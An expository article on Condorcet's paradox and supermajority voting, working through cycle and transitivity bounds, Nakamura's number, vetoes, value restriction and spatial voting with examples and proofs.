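# Condorcet's paradox and the intransitivity of supermajority preference

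## How majority preferences can run in a circle

Condorcet's paradox is that majority preferences can run in a circle even when every voter ranks the options in a consistent order. When a group compares three or more options two at a time, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, published this observation in 1785. It is part of social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' votes, rankings or judgments into collective decisions. A related difficulty arises when a group requires a supermajority, such as two thirds or three quarters of the votes, before it counts one option as better than another.

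### Three voters, three options

Three voters are enough to produce the paradox. Voter 1 ranks A first, B second and C third. Voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. They vote on two options at a time, and each voter chooses the option they rank higher.

| Vote | Voter 1 (A, B, C) | Voter 2 (B, C, A) | Voter 3 (C, A, B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins, 2 to 1 |
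| B against C | B | B | C | B wins, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C wins, 2 to 1 |

Whichever option the group chooses, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative. If it chooses A, voters 2 and 3 prefer C. If it chooses B, voters 1 and 3 prefer A, and if it chooses C, voters 1 and 2 prefer B.

Each voter's preferences in the example are consistent. The circle is puzzling because we talk about "the majority" as if it were one group of people with one set of views. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that such a circle always involves at least three different majorities. Here voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Any two of these majorities share a member, as any two majorities of the same electorate must, but no voter belongs to all three.

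The cycle depends on the mix of rankings, not the size of the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example with a third of the group holding each ranking, so an electorate of 300 would produce three votes of 200 to 100. But if voter 3 swaps A and B and ranks the options C, B, A, then B beats A, B beats C, and C beats A. The group then ranks the options B, C, A, with no cycle.

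Miller describes a construction, due to McGarvey in 1953, that can produce any pattern of pairwise wins and losses among any number of options. For each pair in which x should beat y, the construction adds two voters who both rank x above y and disagree about every other pair. Their votes cancel on all the other pairs, so x beats y by two votes. Repeating this for every pair of m options takes m(m − 1) voters, so twelve voters are enough for any pattern among four options, including a circle through all four.

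### Terms

A *profile* is the list of every voter's ranking of the options. A person's or group's preference relation is *transitive* if preferring x to y and y to z always implies preferring x to z. A *cycle* is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A relation without cycles is *acyclic*.

A relation can be acyclic without being transitive. Suppose x beats y and y beats z, but neither x nor z has enough votes to beat the other. There is no circle, but transitivity fails because x does not beat z. This cannot happen under simple majority voting if the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks two options equally, because every pair then has a winner. It becomes possible once a win requires more than a bare majority.

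A *Condorcet winner* is an option that a majority prefers to each other option, taken one at a time. (Some writers also count an option that ties with a rival.) It need not be the first choice of many voters. *Voting Methods*, an introductory survey, gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate C gets only six first places, against eight for A and seven for B, yet C beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. The three-voter example has no Condorcet winner.

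The *threshold* is the number of votes q, out of n voters, that one option needs to beat another. A *supermajority rule* is pairwise voting with a threshold above a simple majority, such as 67 of 100. If neither option reaches the threshold, the pair is undecided. An option is *undefeated* if no other option beats it at the given threshold, and several options may be undefeated at once. Many supermajority rules used in practice also have a *status quo*, the option that stays in force unless another gets enough votes to replace it.

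### The case for majority rule

With just two options no circle can form, and majority voting has a strong claim to be the fair way to choose. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, turned that claim into a theorem. Each voter votes for A, votes for B or abstains, and a rule converts the votes into a result. May asked for four things:

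- Decisiveness: every possible combination of votes has exactly one result, which is A, B or a tie. (Later writers usually speak of "universal domain".)
- Anonymity: the result depends on how many people voted each way and not on who they were.
- Neutrality: if every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too.
- Positive responsiveness: if A was winning or tied, and somebody then moves towards A while nobody else moves, A wins.

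Simple majority voting satisfies all four conditions, and no other rule does.

Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the short proof in steps. If A and B receive equal numbers of votes and the rule picks A, then by neutrality it must pick B when every vote is reversed. But reversing the votes leaves the totals unchanged, so by anonymity the rule must still pick A. This is a contradiction, so the result must be a tie. If one abstainer then votes for A, A wins by positive responsiveness, and it keeps winning as its lead grows. By neutrality, the same holds for B.

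Supermajority rules therefore have to break one of the conditions, and which one depends on what happens when neither option reaches the threshold. Suppose A needs two thirds of the votes to win, and B, the status quo, wins otherwise. This rule breaks neutrality, because 60 votes out of 100 are enough for B to win but not for A. People may want this bias, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the presumption of innocence in a jury trial as a case where favouring one side is defensible.

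Suppose instead that there is no default, and that either option needs 67 votes in 100. This rule treats the options alike but violates positive responsiveness. If the vote is 50 to 50 and one voter changes sides, the pair remains undecided, whereas May's condition requires that change to break the tie. Miller splits the condition into two requirements, that votes never count against the option they support and that a deadlock ends as soon as anyone's vote changes. A supermajority rule without a default meets the first but not the second. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* observes that, if an undecided pair is read as collective indifference, the two-thirds rule is also anonymous and neutral, and follows the voters whenever they are unanimous.

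May thought that his theorem extended beyond two options, because a group's choice from a longer list could be built up from its preference on each pair. Kenneth Arrow, the American economist whose own theorem is discussed below, objected that this works only if the pairwise preferences are transitive. Hansen illustrates the objection with a cycle in which the group prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. These preferences don't determine what the group should choose from all three. Arrow added that with three or more options many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting, which counts only first places, and methods that add up points for rank. The theorem therefore singles out majority rule only when there are two options, where cycles cannot occur.

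### From Llull to Arrow

McLean and London (1992), in *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting*, trace the earliest known discussion of votes among several options to a letter that Pliny the Younger wrote around the year 105, long before Condorcet. Pliny had noticed that a three-way vote might have a different result from a vote between two of the options followed by a vote between the winner and the third.

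Ramon Llull (about 1232–1316), a Majorcan philosopher and mystic, proposed comparing candidates for church offices in pairs. In his 1283 novel *Blaquerna*, a convent elects its abbess this way, comparing nine candidates in 36 pairs. Whether Llull also saw the paradox is in dispute. Popular accounts sometimes credit him with discovering it, but McLean and London did not. They took the novel to mean that the electors add up each candidate's votes across all her comparisons, rather than counting the comparisons she wins. In a footnote, they remarked that if there were more evidence for the second reading, Llull would have anticipated Condorcet's discovery of cycles by 500 years, but they thought that reading strained the text too far.

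Some of that evidence has since turned up. In *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) edited another of his tracts for the first time. In the method it describes, electors mark one dot for the winner of each comparison, and the candidate with the most dots takes the office. If candidates tie, the electors vote again between them, and a second tie is settled by drawing lots. In *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings*, Drton, Hägele and colleagues also interpret the novel's method as a count of victories.

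In the three-voter example each option would earn one dot, so Llull did have a procedure for the kind of deadlock that a cycle produces. But ties on dots can also come from tied comparisons, for which Llull awards a dot to both candidates, and he never describes a circle of majorities in the tract. It is safer to conclude that Llull proposed the method, and that nobody has shown he saw the paradox. Colomer (2013), in *Ramon Llull*, claims more modestly that Llull's exhaustive comparisons produce a winner more effectively than Condorcet's system does. This is plausible because somebody always has the most victories, even when nobody wins every comparison.

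The modern debate began in Paris. In 1770 Jean-Charles de Borda told the Royal Academy of Sciences that plurality voting could elect a candidate whom more than half the voters thought the worst. He proposed giving candidates points according to their place in each voter's ranking. Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785 raised two difficulties. Borda's points could pass over a candidate who beat every other in a straight contest. In the 21-voter example above they do exactly that, with 44 points for B and 38 for C, the Condorcet winner. The more alarming discovery was that there might be no such candidate to pass over. (The three-voter example is a later simplification; McLean and London note that Condorcet used a different case.)

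The same book also contains an argument for trusting majorities, now called Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror is independently more likely than not to judge a question of fact correctly, the majority is more reliable than any single juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows.

By about 1820 Condorcet's work had been forgotten. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, independently rediscovered much of it and introduced the word "cycle" in 1876, but he too found few readers. The Scottish economist Duncan Black brought their work to the attention of modern scholars in the mid-twentieth century, at about the time Arrow gave the subject its present form.

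### Arrow's theorem and the larger majority

Arrow's 1951 theorem applies to every method of turning individual rankings into a collective preference, not just majority voting. It shows that with three or more options and at least two voters, no method meets all five of the following conditions. The method must accept every possible profile. It must produce an ordering, meaning a transitive relation that covers every pair, with ties allowed. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must prefer x to y. The group's preference between x and y may depend only on how its members rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, there must be no dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

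Pairwise majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement that group preferences form an ordering, and Condorcet's example proves that it fails that one. Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, review a proof by D'Antoni for the case in which neither the voters' rankings nor the group's may contain ties. The proof shows that any method that respects unanimity, treats each pair independently and has no dictator must produce a cycle from some set of voters' rankings. Livson and Prokopenko later extended the argument to rankings with ties. On this account, Arrow's theorem is a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox in a strict sense.

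Writers disagree about what Arrow's theorem means for democracy. The political scientist William Riker took it as proof that populist democracy is impossible. Others, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, deny that it is reasonable to demand all of Arrow's conditions at once.

Arrow's theorem also applies to supermajority rules. A two-thirds rule without a default accepts every profile of individual rankings, respects unanimity, considers each pair of options separately and has no dictator, so it must fail to produce an ordering for some profile. The same is true of a three-quarters or 99 per cent rule. The failure can be a cycle, or a chain in which A beats B and B beats C but neither A nor C reaches the threshold against the other. The theorem does not determine which of these occurs under a high threshold.

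In the electorate of 300, each majority has exactly 200 members, so the circle remains if a decision requires 200 votes. If it requires 201, all three pairs become undecided, which removes the circle but leaves A, B and C all undefeated. This is only one profile with three options, so it does not show whether requiring a larger majority removes circles in general or whether they can return in other profiles with more options.

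## Proofs about supermajorities: cycles and broken chains

In the electorate of 300, raising the threshold from 200 votes to 201 removed the cycle among A, B and C, but adding a fourth option, D, can create another. Suppose the voters split into four groups of 75, which rank the options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC from best to worst. Only the voters who put B first prefer B to A, so A beats B by 225 votes to 75. B beats C, C beats D and D beats A by the same score, so the cycle remains at any threshold up to 225 votes.

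For a fixed number of options, a high enough threshold prevents cycles, but the group's preference can still be intransitive. Even with three options, every threshold short of unanimity allows a broken chain, in which x beats y and y beats z but neither x nor z beats the other. The proofs use little more than counting.

### How many options a cycle needs

In a cycle of k options, x₁ beats x₂, x₂ beats x₃, and so on until xₖ beats x₁. Every voter with a consistent ranking opposes at least one of these steps, because anyone who agrees with all the steps from x₁ down to xₖ ranks x₁ above xₖ, and so opposes the last step, in which xₖ beats x₁.

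If the threshold is q of n votes, no step can have more than n − q opponents. The k steps together can have at most k(n − q), and each of the n voters has to be among them at least once. So a cycle requires k(n − q) ≥ n, which is the same as

q ≤ n(k − 1)/k.

If the threshold is higher than (k − 1)/k, no cycle of k options can form, and neither can a shorter one, because (k − 1)/k gets smaller as k does. The proof assumes only that no individual's preferences run in a circle. Those preferences need not be transitive, and voters may rank some options equally (a voter who is indifferent about a step in the cycle counts as opposing it).

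When the threshold q is at most n(k − 1)/k, some profile produces a cycle. We can build one by dividing the voters into k groups of nearly equal size. The first group ranks the options x₁, x₂, …, xₖ, and each later group moves the top option of the previous group's ranking to the bottom. This is the *cyclic-shift profile*, and the four groups of 75 are an example. The only voters who oppose a step are the group that ranks the losing option first, which is one kth of the electorate, so every step wins with a share of (k − 1)/k. If n is not a multiple of k, the largest group has n/k voters, rounded up, which is still at most n − q because n − q is a whole number at least as large as n/k.

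For an electorate of 300 the bound gives these figures:

| Threshold | Votes needed | Opponents allowed per step | Fewest options that can form a cycle | Fewest if one more vote is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 200 | 100 | 3 | 4 |
| 75 per cent | 225 | 75 | 4 | 5 |
| 90 per cent | 270 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| 99 per cent | 297 | 3 | 100 | 150 |

In *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, MacIver uses the cyclic-shift profile to show that no supermajority rule excludes cycles in general, but also writes that a two-thirds requirement rules them out for three candidates. That is correct if the winner needs more than two thirds of the votes. If exactly two thirds is enough, the three votes of 200 to 100 form a cycle.

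Ballots rarely list a hundred candidates, but a legislature that can set a tax at any rate or word a bill in any way has far more than a hundred options, so the bottom row of the table can apply to real decisions. The counting argument does not establish how likely voters' rankings are to fall into such a pattern.

Pongou and Tondji's *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity* (2020) traces the study of thresholds and numbers of options to a few early papers, including Craven (1971) and Ferejohn and Grether's *On a class of rational social decision procedures* (1974). It also cites Greenberg's bound for policies that vary continuously and Caplin and Nalebuff's 64 per cent rule, both of which depend on restricting voters' preferences.

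### Nakamura's number

A more general form of the bound also covers rules that give some voters more weight than others. A set of voters is a *winning coalition* if x beats y whenever all its members prefer x to y. *Nakamura's number*, named after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. Under a threshold of q votes out of n, the smallest winning coalitions each leave out n − q voters, so it takes n/(n − q) of them, rounded up, for every voter to be left out of at least one. With a threshold of 67 votes out of 100, n/(n − q) is 100/33, or about 3.03, so Nakamura's number is 4. With 90 out of 100, it is 10.

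Ishikawa and Nakamura (1979) state Nakamura's theorem in *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game*. A rule with a finite set of options leaves at least one of them undefeated in every profile if there are fewer options than Nakamura's number, or if some voter belongs to every winning coalition. Otherwise, there is a profile in which every option loses to another.

Their proof uses the same idea as the cyclic shift. Suppose no voter belongs to every coalition in some set, and there are as many options as coalitions in the set. Arrange the options in a circle and assign one coalition to each. Let each voter's ranking start with an option whose coalition does not include that voter, and then follow the circle round. Every member of an option's coalition then prefers the option just before it in the circle, so every option loses.

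For the converse, suppose that every option loses to some other. If we start at any option and keep moving to one that beats the current one, we must eventually return to an option we have already visited, because there are finitely many. This gives a cycle. At each step of the cycle, a winning coalition prefers the new option to the previous one. A voter who belonged to all these coalitions would have circular preferences, so the coalitions have no common member, and there are at most as many of them as there are options.

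Ishikawa and Nakamura also derive a theorem by Polishchuk about rules that set a different threshold for each option. For each option, take the largest number of voters who can oppose it without preventing it from beating a rival. Every profile has an undefeated option exactly when these numbers add up to less than n. Suppose 100 legislators choose between the present law, which needs 51 votes to beat a rival, and two reforms, which need 75 each. The numbers are 49, 25 and 25, a total of 99, so the three options cannot form a cycle. If one reform needs only 74 votes, the total is 100 and a cycle becomes possible. A uniform threshold of 67 also gives a total of 99. A legislature can therefore keep a bare majority for one option without risking a cycle if it makes the others harder to adopt.

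Packel (1980), in *Power Structure and Cardinality Restrictions for Paretian Social Choice Rules*, shows that much of this limit remains under procedures other than pairwise voting. He considers any method that always selects at least one option and never selects an option if everybody prefers some particular alternative to it. If any q voters who prefer x to y can together keep y from being selected, the method can handle at most (n − 1)/(n − q) options, rounded down. This is always one less than Nakamura's number. With 100 voters, the maximum is three options when q is 67 and nine when q is 90.

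### What a veto changes

A voter who belongs to every winning coalition has a *veto*, since no option can beat another without that voter's support. A veto makes cycles impossible for any number of options, even if the threshold is otherwise low. Suppose an option needs 51 votes out of 100 to beat another, and one of the 51 must be the chair's. Every step of a cycle would then need the chair's support, so the chair's preferences would have to be cyclic. Requiring unanimity also rules out cycles, because it gives everyone a veto. If the threshold is 99 votes out of 100, nobody has a veto, and a hundred options are enough for a cycle.

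Without a veto, every rule of this kind fails at some number of options. Each voter is left out of at least one winning coalition, so choosing one such coalition for each of the n voters gives at most n coalitions with no voter in common. Nakamura's number therefore cannot be larger than n. Packel reaches a similar conclusion for his wider class of methods. Once there are at least as many options as voters, some voters must belong to every coalition that can block an option, though in general they still need support from others to get their way. If the method must treat all voters alike, it has to require unanimity, which Packel warns may be highly indecisive.

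A veto may cover only some pairs of options. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, study rules that never produce a cycle and that satisfy Arrow's requirements of accepting every profile of preferences, respecting unanimity and treating each pair independently. They show that if there are more options than voters, some individual must be able to veto a minimum number of the pairwise decisions, and that this minimum depends on how many options and voters there are. Such a rule might, for example, give a finance minister a veto over some comparisons and not others.

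Pongou and Tondji change the procedure instead of the threshold. In their model, a winning coalition can propose to replace the status quo, opponents can threaten an amendment, and the sponsors can then withdraw the proposal. For example, if the three voters have rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and A is the status quo, voters 2 and 3 would like to replace it with C. But voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C and could amend the proposal to B. Voter 3 likes B less than A, and so has a reason not to support replacing A.

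Pongou and Tondji find that if no voter is indifferent between options, simple majority rule leaves some option stable in this sense, however many options there are. If voters can be indifferent, a simple majority is enough for up to four options, and beyond that the required threshold rises. The majorities still form a cycle in their model, but an option is stable because some members of the majority against it expect to lose if they act.

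### Chains that break

Suppose 70 voters out of 100 prefer x to y, and 70 prefer y to z. At most 60 voters lack one or both of these preferences, so at least 40 hold both and therefore prefer x to z. In general, if a share a of the voters prefers x to y and a share b prefers y to z, then a share of at least a + b − 1 prefers x to z.

The two votes guarantee no more support for x over z than that. Voters who support x over y but not y over z may rank the options z, x, y, and those who support y over z but not x over y may rank them y, z, x. Both groups prefer z to x. If everybody outside the overlap has one of these two rankings, support for x over z is exactly a + b − 1.

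For transitivity, this guaranteed share would also have to reach the threshold. Two votes that just reach a threshold share t guarantee only 2t − 1, which is less than t unless t is 1. So with three options, transitivity can fail at every threshold short of unanimity. Suppose the threshold is 99 votes out of 100, and 98 voters rank x, y, z, one ranks z, x, y and one ranks y, z, x. Then x beats y and y beats z by 99 votes to 1, but x does not beat z because only 98 voters prefer x to z.

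Few people would mind that failure, since 98 people in 100 still prefer x to z. Broken chains matter more at lower thresholds. For example, in a group of 100 voters, 40 might rank x over y over z, 30 might rank z over x over y, and 30 might rank y over z over x. The first and second groups prefer x to y, by 70 votes to 30. The first and third prefer y to z, also by 70 to 30. But the second and third prefer z to x, by 60 to 40.

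| Votes needed | x against y (70–30) | y against z (70–30) | z against x (60–40) | Group preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 60 | x wins | y wins | z wins | Cycle |
| 61 to 70 | x wins | y wins | Undecided | Broken chain |
| 71 to 100 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | No preference between any two |

Suppose the threshold is 67 votes out of 100 and the group currently has z. The group votes to replace z with y, and later to replace y with x, with 70 votes in favor each time. It has moved from z to x, although 60 members prefer z to x. A direct motion to replace z with x would have received only 40 votes and failed even under simple majority rule. The supermajority requirement now protects x, because the 60 members who prefer z are too few to restore it by a direct motion.

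A threshold above three quarters prevents this in two steps, since 2t − 1 is then more than half, but it can still happen in longer chains. Each extra step can remove another n − q votes, so after m steps the final option is sure of only n − m(n − q) votes against the starting one. With a 90 per cent threshold, this minimum falls to zero after ten steps.

An example with ten voters and eleven options, numbered 0 to 10, shows that this can happen. Voter 1 ranks the options 0, 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Voter 2 ranks them 1, 0, 10, 9 and so on down to 2. Each voter starts one number higher than the previous voter, counts down to 0, and then continues down from 10. Voter 10 therefore ranks them 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0, with 10 last.

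The group starts with option 0 and votes on moving to option 1. Only voter 1 objects, so the motion passes by nine votes to one. Only voter 2 objects to the move from 1 to 2, only voter 3 to the move from 2 to 3, and so on. After ten such votes the group has option 10, which all ten voters rank below option 0, even though each voter was on the winning side in nine of the ten votes. A motion to return to option 0 would pass unanimously, and the same series of votes could then begin again.

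This result depends on the order of the motions and on voters judging each one without looking ahead. A voter who foresaw the whole series would have a reason to oppose the early motions. Still, each voter's preferences are consistent, and no single vote looks suspicious. Ten decisions in a row can each win 90 per cent support and still lead to an outcome that every voter considers worse than the original.

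This drift cannot occur under unanimity, because if everyone prefers each new option to the one before, everyone prefers the final option to the first. But unanimity leaves some pairs undecided, and treating the options in those pairs as equally good can lead to a contradiction. Suppose one voter ranks the options x, y, z and another ranks them z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, but they disagree about x and z and about y and z, so those two pairs are undecided. If "undecided" meant "equally good", x would be as good as z and z as good as y, so x should be as good as y, even though both voters prefer x.

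The unanimity rule therefore gives the group transitive preferences but not an ordering in Arrow's sense, which requires ties to be transitive too. So the rule can respect unanimity, treat pairs independently and have no dictator without contradicting Arrow's theorem. An undecided pair is one that the rule has not ranked, and the votes give no grounds for treating the two options as equal.

### Why checking three options at a time is not enough

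Under simple majority voting without ties, a group with a cycle of any length also has a cycle of three, so checking the options three at a time is enough to tell whether a cycle exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. The vote between A and C must have a winner. If C wins, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A wins, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this argument shortens any longer cycle to three options.

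Supermajority voting removes this shortcut, because the vote between A and C may be undecided. Four voters are enough to show this, one for each of the rankings at the start of this section: A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; C, D, A, B; and D, A, B, C. With a 75 per cent threshold, an option needs three votes to win. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three votes to one, but A ties with C and B ties with D. Any three options include one of these tied pairs, so no three form a cycle, even though each of the four loses to another.

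A 75 per cent threshold is above the two-thirds bound for three options, so it rules out three-option cycles in every profile but still allows four-option cycles. At 90 per cent, the shortest possible cycle has ten options, so checking every set of nine options could miss a cycle.

Checking triples is enough to test transitivity, however, because its definition refers to three options at a time. In the four-voter example, A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. We can see from that triple that transitivity fails, but not that the failure is part of a cycle.

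### An exact test for transitivity

The results so far concern what can happen in some profile. Xefteris (2011), in *Consistency in (Super-)Majority Decision*, gives a condition that determines whether a particular group's own profile gives a transitive relation at any chosen threshold from simple majority to unanimity. He also requires undecided pairs to be transitive, so the condition tests for a full ordering.

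The test begins by cancelling voters whose rankings are exact opposites. A voter with the ranking x, y, z and another with z, y, x disagree about all three pairs of options, so removing both takes one vote from each side of every comparison. The threshold falls by one each time two voters are removed, so the results don't change. Three options have six possible rankings, which form three opposite pairs, so the voters who remain after cancelling have at most three different rankings.

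The next step is to count how often each option comes first and last among the remaining voters. The group's relation is transitive if some option comes first often enough to reach the reduced threshold, because that option beats both others. It is also transitive if some option comes last that often, because that option loses to both others. The third transitive case is that all three pairs are undecided, which happens when enough voters rank each option first, and enough rank it last, for either group to block a decision on its own. Xefteris proves that transitivity fails in every other case.

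Xefteris assumes an odd number of voters, but the counting also works for the hundred-voter example. None of its three rankings is the opposite of another, so no voters cancel out. Option x has 40 first places and 30 last places, y has 30 of each, and z has 30 first places and 40 last. At a threshold of 67, no option has 67 first or last places. Blocking a decision takes 34 voters, and y's 30 first places are too few, so the relation is not transitive. At a threshold of 71, blocking takes only 30 voters, and every option has at least that many first and last places. The relation is then transitive, but only because all three pairs are undecided.

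With four or more options, the test must be repeated for every triple. The cancelling has to be redone each time, because voters whose overall rankings are not opposite may still rank a particular three options in opposite orders. Other conditions for consistent majorities restrict which rankings voters may hold. Xefteris points out that a profile can violate those conditions and still produce a transitive relation, because the number of voters with each ranking also matters.

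### Requiring a margin

Some rules require a minimum lead over the rival option instead of a minimum number of votes. If everyone votes and has a strict preference, each lead requirement is equivalent to a vote requirement. In a group of 100, an option leads by at least 34 votes exactly when it gets at least 67. The two requirements can differ when some people are indifferent. If 40 people vote for an option, 5 vote against it and 55 are indifferent, it leads by 35 votes but has only 40 of the 67 votes required.

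Llamazares and Pérez-Asurmendi (2014), in *Triple-acyclicity in majorities based on difference in support*, study a version in which voters also report how strongly they prefer one option to another. Each voter divides one unit of support between the two options, giving it all to one if the preference is absolute and half to each if the voter is indifferent. The first option wins if its total exceeds the other's by more than a fixed margin. They ask how large the margin must be to exclude cycles of three options.

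The margin needed to rule out cycles depends on how consistent the strengths of each voter's preferences are. Suppose that whenever a voter prefers x to y and y to z, their preference for x over z is at least as strong as the weaker of those two. Then a margin of one third of the number of voters is enough, and any smaller margin can allow a cycle. This matches the two-thirds bound, because a lead of one third means two thirds of the support against one third.

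If the voter only has to prefer x to z by any amount, however small, the required margin doubles to about two thirds of the number of voters. A voter can then give a full unit of support to x over y and to y over z, but only slightly more than half a unit to x over z. In a cycle from x to y to z and back to x, that voter contributes almost 2.5 units out of three, compared with two from a voter with all-or-nothing preferences. With three such voters in a cyclic shift, each option can get nearly 2.5 units of support against just over 0.5 for the next. The lead is just under two units, or two thirds of the number of voters. Letting people report intensities therefore makes cycles harder to exclude, unless those intensities are consistent.

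Llamazares and Pérez-Asurmendi also tried a stricter condition, under which the preference for x over z must be at least as strong as the stronger of the other two preferences. A margin of one third still suffices, and no smaller margin does if the number of voters is a multiple of three. For other numbers of voters, they left a small gap between the margins they proved safe and those they proved unsafe. They conjectured that the margins in the gap are safe, but proved it only for two voters.

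Transitivity again requires much stronger conditions. In earlier work with García-Lapresta, which their 2014 paper summarises, they found that transitivity can fail at any margin smaller than the number of voters minus one, however consistent each voter's preference intensities are. For a group of 100, the lead has to exceed 99, which requires near-unanimity. Even above that level, they could guarantee transitivity only if each voter's preference for x over z is at least as strong as the average of that voter's preferences for x over y and y over z.

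Their margins exclude cycles of three options, but longer cycles are still possible. In the group of four voters, one third of the votes is about 1.33, so a rule that requires a lead of more than 1.5 votes excludes three-option cycles. But each step in the cycle from A to B to C to D and back to A wins by three votes to one, a lead of two, so the cycle meets the requirement.

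## Proofs about restricted preferences and policy spaces

In Condorcet's example, each of the three options is some voter's last choice. That would be surprising on many questions. For example, few people choosing between low, moderate and high spending on a library would like moderate spending least. If voters' rankings share enough structure of this kind, majority preference cannot cycle and supermajority preference is transitive. Such structure is plausible when the options differ in one quantity, such as an amount of money, but much harder to find when they differ in several.

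### The median on a line

A profile is *single-peaked* if we can arrange the options along the same line for every voter, so that each voter has one favourite and likes the options less and less in either direction from it. Voters can disagree about which option is best and about how to compare options on opposite sides of their favourites. In *Models in Political Economy*, Osborne (2025) suggests that the assumption may be reasonable when the options are amounts that a society could spend on some purpose.

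Suppose five councillors' favourite library budgets are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 million. The median, or middle value, is 5 million. The councillors who favour 2, 3 and 5 million vote for the median over any larger budget, because the larger budget is further from their favourites in the same direction. The councillors who favour 5, 6 and 9 million vote for the median over any smaller budget for the same reason. The median therefore beats every other budget.

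The proof works for any odd number of voters, since more than half of them have favourites at or below the median and more than half at or above it. With an even number there are two middle favourites, and neither can lose. Duncan Black published this result, the *median voter theorem*, in 1948.

The theorem also rules out cycles, provided that the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks two options equally. If we remove some options, the rankings of the rest are still single-peaked, so the rest also have a Condorcet winner. But the options in a cycle have no Condorcet winner among them, because each loses to another in the cycle.

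Majority preference can be intransitive even when there is a Condorcet winner. In one of Osborne's examples, three voters rank four options, from best to worst, as abcd, adbc and acdb. Every voter ranks a first, so a is the Condorcet winner, but majorities prefer b to c, c to d and d to b.

The majority may disagree with the median voter about two options if neither is that voter's favourite. They agree on every pair if preferences are *single-crossing*, meaning we can line the voters up, perhaps from poorest to richest, so that for any two options the supporters of one all stand to the left of the supporters of the other. Osborne points out that this is plausible in some economic models where people differ mainly in one characteristic, such as earning power.

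Single-peakedness is a strong assumption when there are many options. A ranking that fits a given line must end with one of the line's two outermost options, and the same is true of the options that remain once we remove it. A line of m options therefore allows 2^(m − 1) rankings. With five options that is 16 of the 120 possible rankings, and with ten it is 512 of more than 3.6 million. Any one voter's ranking fits some line, so the difficulty lies in finding a line that fits everyone. (Researchers have tested whether discussion helps groups to find one.)

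### Value restriction

In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen found a weaker condition that still excludes cycles. A profile is *value-restricted* if every set of three options contains one that no voter ranks best, one that no voter ranks worst, or one that no voter ranks in the middle. Single-peaked profiles qualify because, of any three options on the line, no voter puts the one between the other two in last place.

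For strict rankings the proof is short. The six possible rankings of x, y and z form two circles:

- x, y, z; y, z, x; z, x, y
- x, z, y; z, y, x; y, x, z

A ranking from one circle and a ranking from the other always agree on the position of exactly one option, and no other ranking puts that option there. For example, only x, y, z and z, y, x have y in the middle. So if a profile lacks at least one ranking from each circle, some option never takes some position, and the profile is value-restricted. If a profile contains a whole circle, every option appears in every position, so the profile is not value-restricted.

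Suppose that x beats y and y beats z at some threshold above one half. The two majorities overlap, so at least one voter ranks the options x, y, z. Since the circle is incomplete, either nobody ranks them y, z, x or nobody ranks them z, x, y. If nobody ranks them y, z, x, everyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z. If nobody ranks them z, x, y, everyone who prefers x to y also prefers x to z. Either way, x has enough votes to beat z, so there is neither a cycle nor a broken chain.

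Ken-ichi Inada showed in 1969 that the restriction is also necessary, in a particular sense. Suppose we specify which rankings voters may hold but not how many voters hold each. If the permitted rankings include a whole circle, the electorate could divide equally among the three, which reproduces Condorcet's paradox. So for strict rankings, value restriction is the weakest condition on permitted rankings that works however the voters divide among them. (The necessary condition is more complicated if voters can rank options equally.)

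A particular electorate can violate the condition and still have a transitive majority preference. In the earlier example where 98 of 100 voters share one ranking, the circle is complete, but simple majority voting gives the same order as those 98 voters.

### Two quantities at once

A council that sets one budget for schools and another for roads is choosing a point on a plane. In the usual model, each voter has an *ideal point*, the combination they like best, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Such preferences are called *Euclidean*. In a vote between x and y, everyone whose ideal point lies on x's side of the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them votes for x.

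Osborne proves that a point x on the plane is undefeated under simple majority rule exactly when every straight line through x has at least half of the ideal points on each side, counting points on the line for both sides. If some line through x has more than half of the ideal points strictly on one side, a point a small step from x towards that side, at right angles to the line, defeats x. If there is no such line, no rival y defeats x. At least half of the voters have ideal points on the line through x at right angles to the direction of y, or on the side away from y, and all of them prefer x.

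An undefeated point therefore has to be a median in every direction, and most electorates have no such point. For example, three voters whose ideal points form a triangle have none. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, define a median line as one with no more than half of the ideal points on either side, and say that every median line must pass through the undefeated point. Each side of the triangle is a median line, because two ideal points lie on it and only one lies off it, but the three sides have no point in common.

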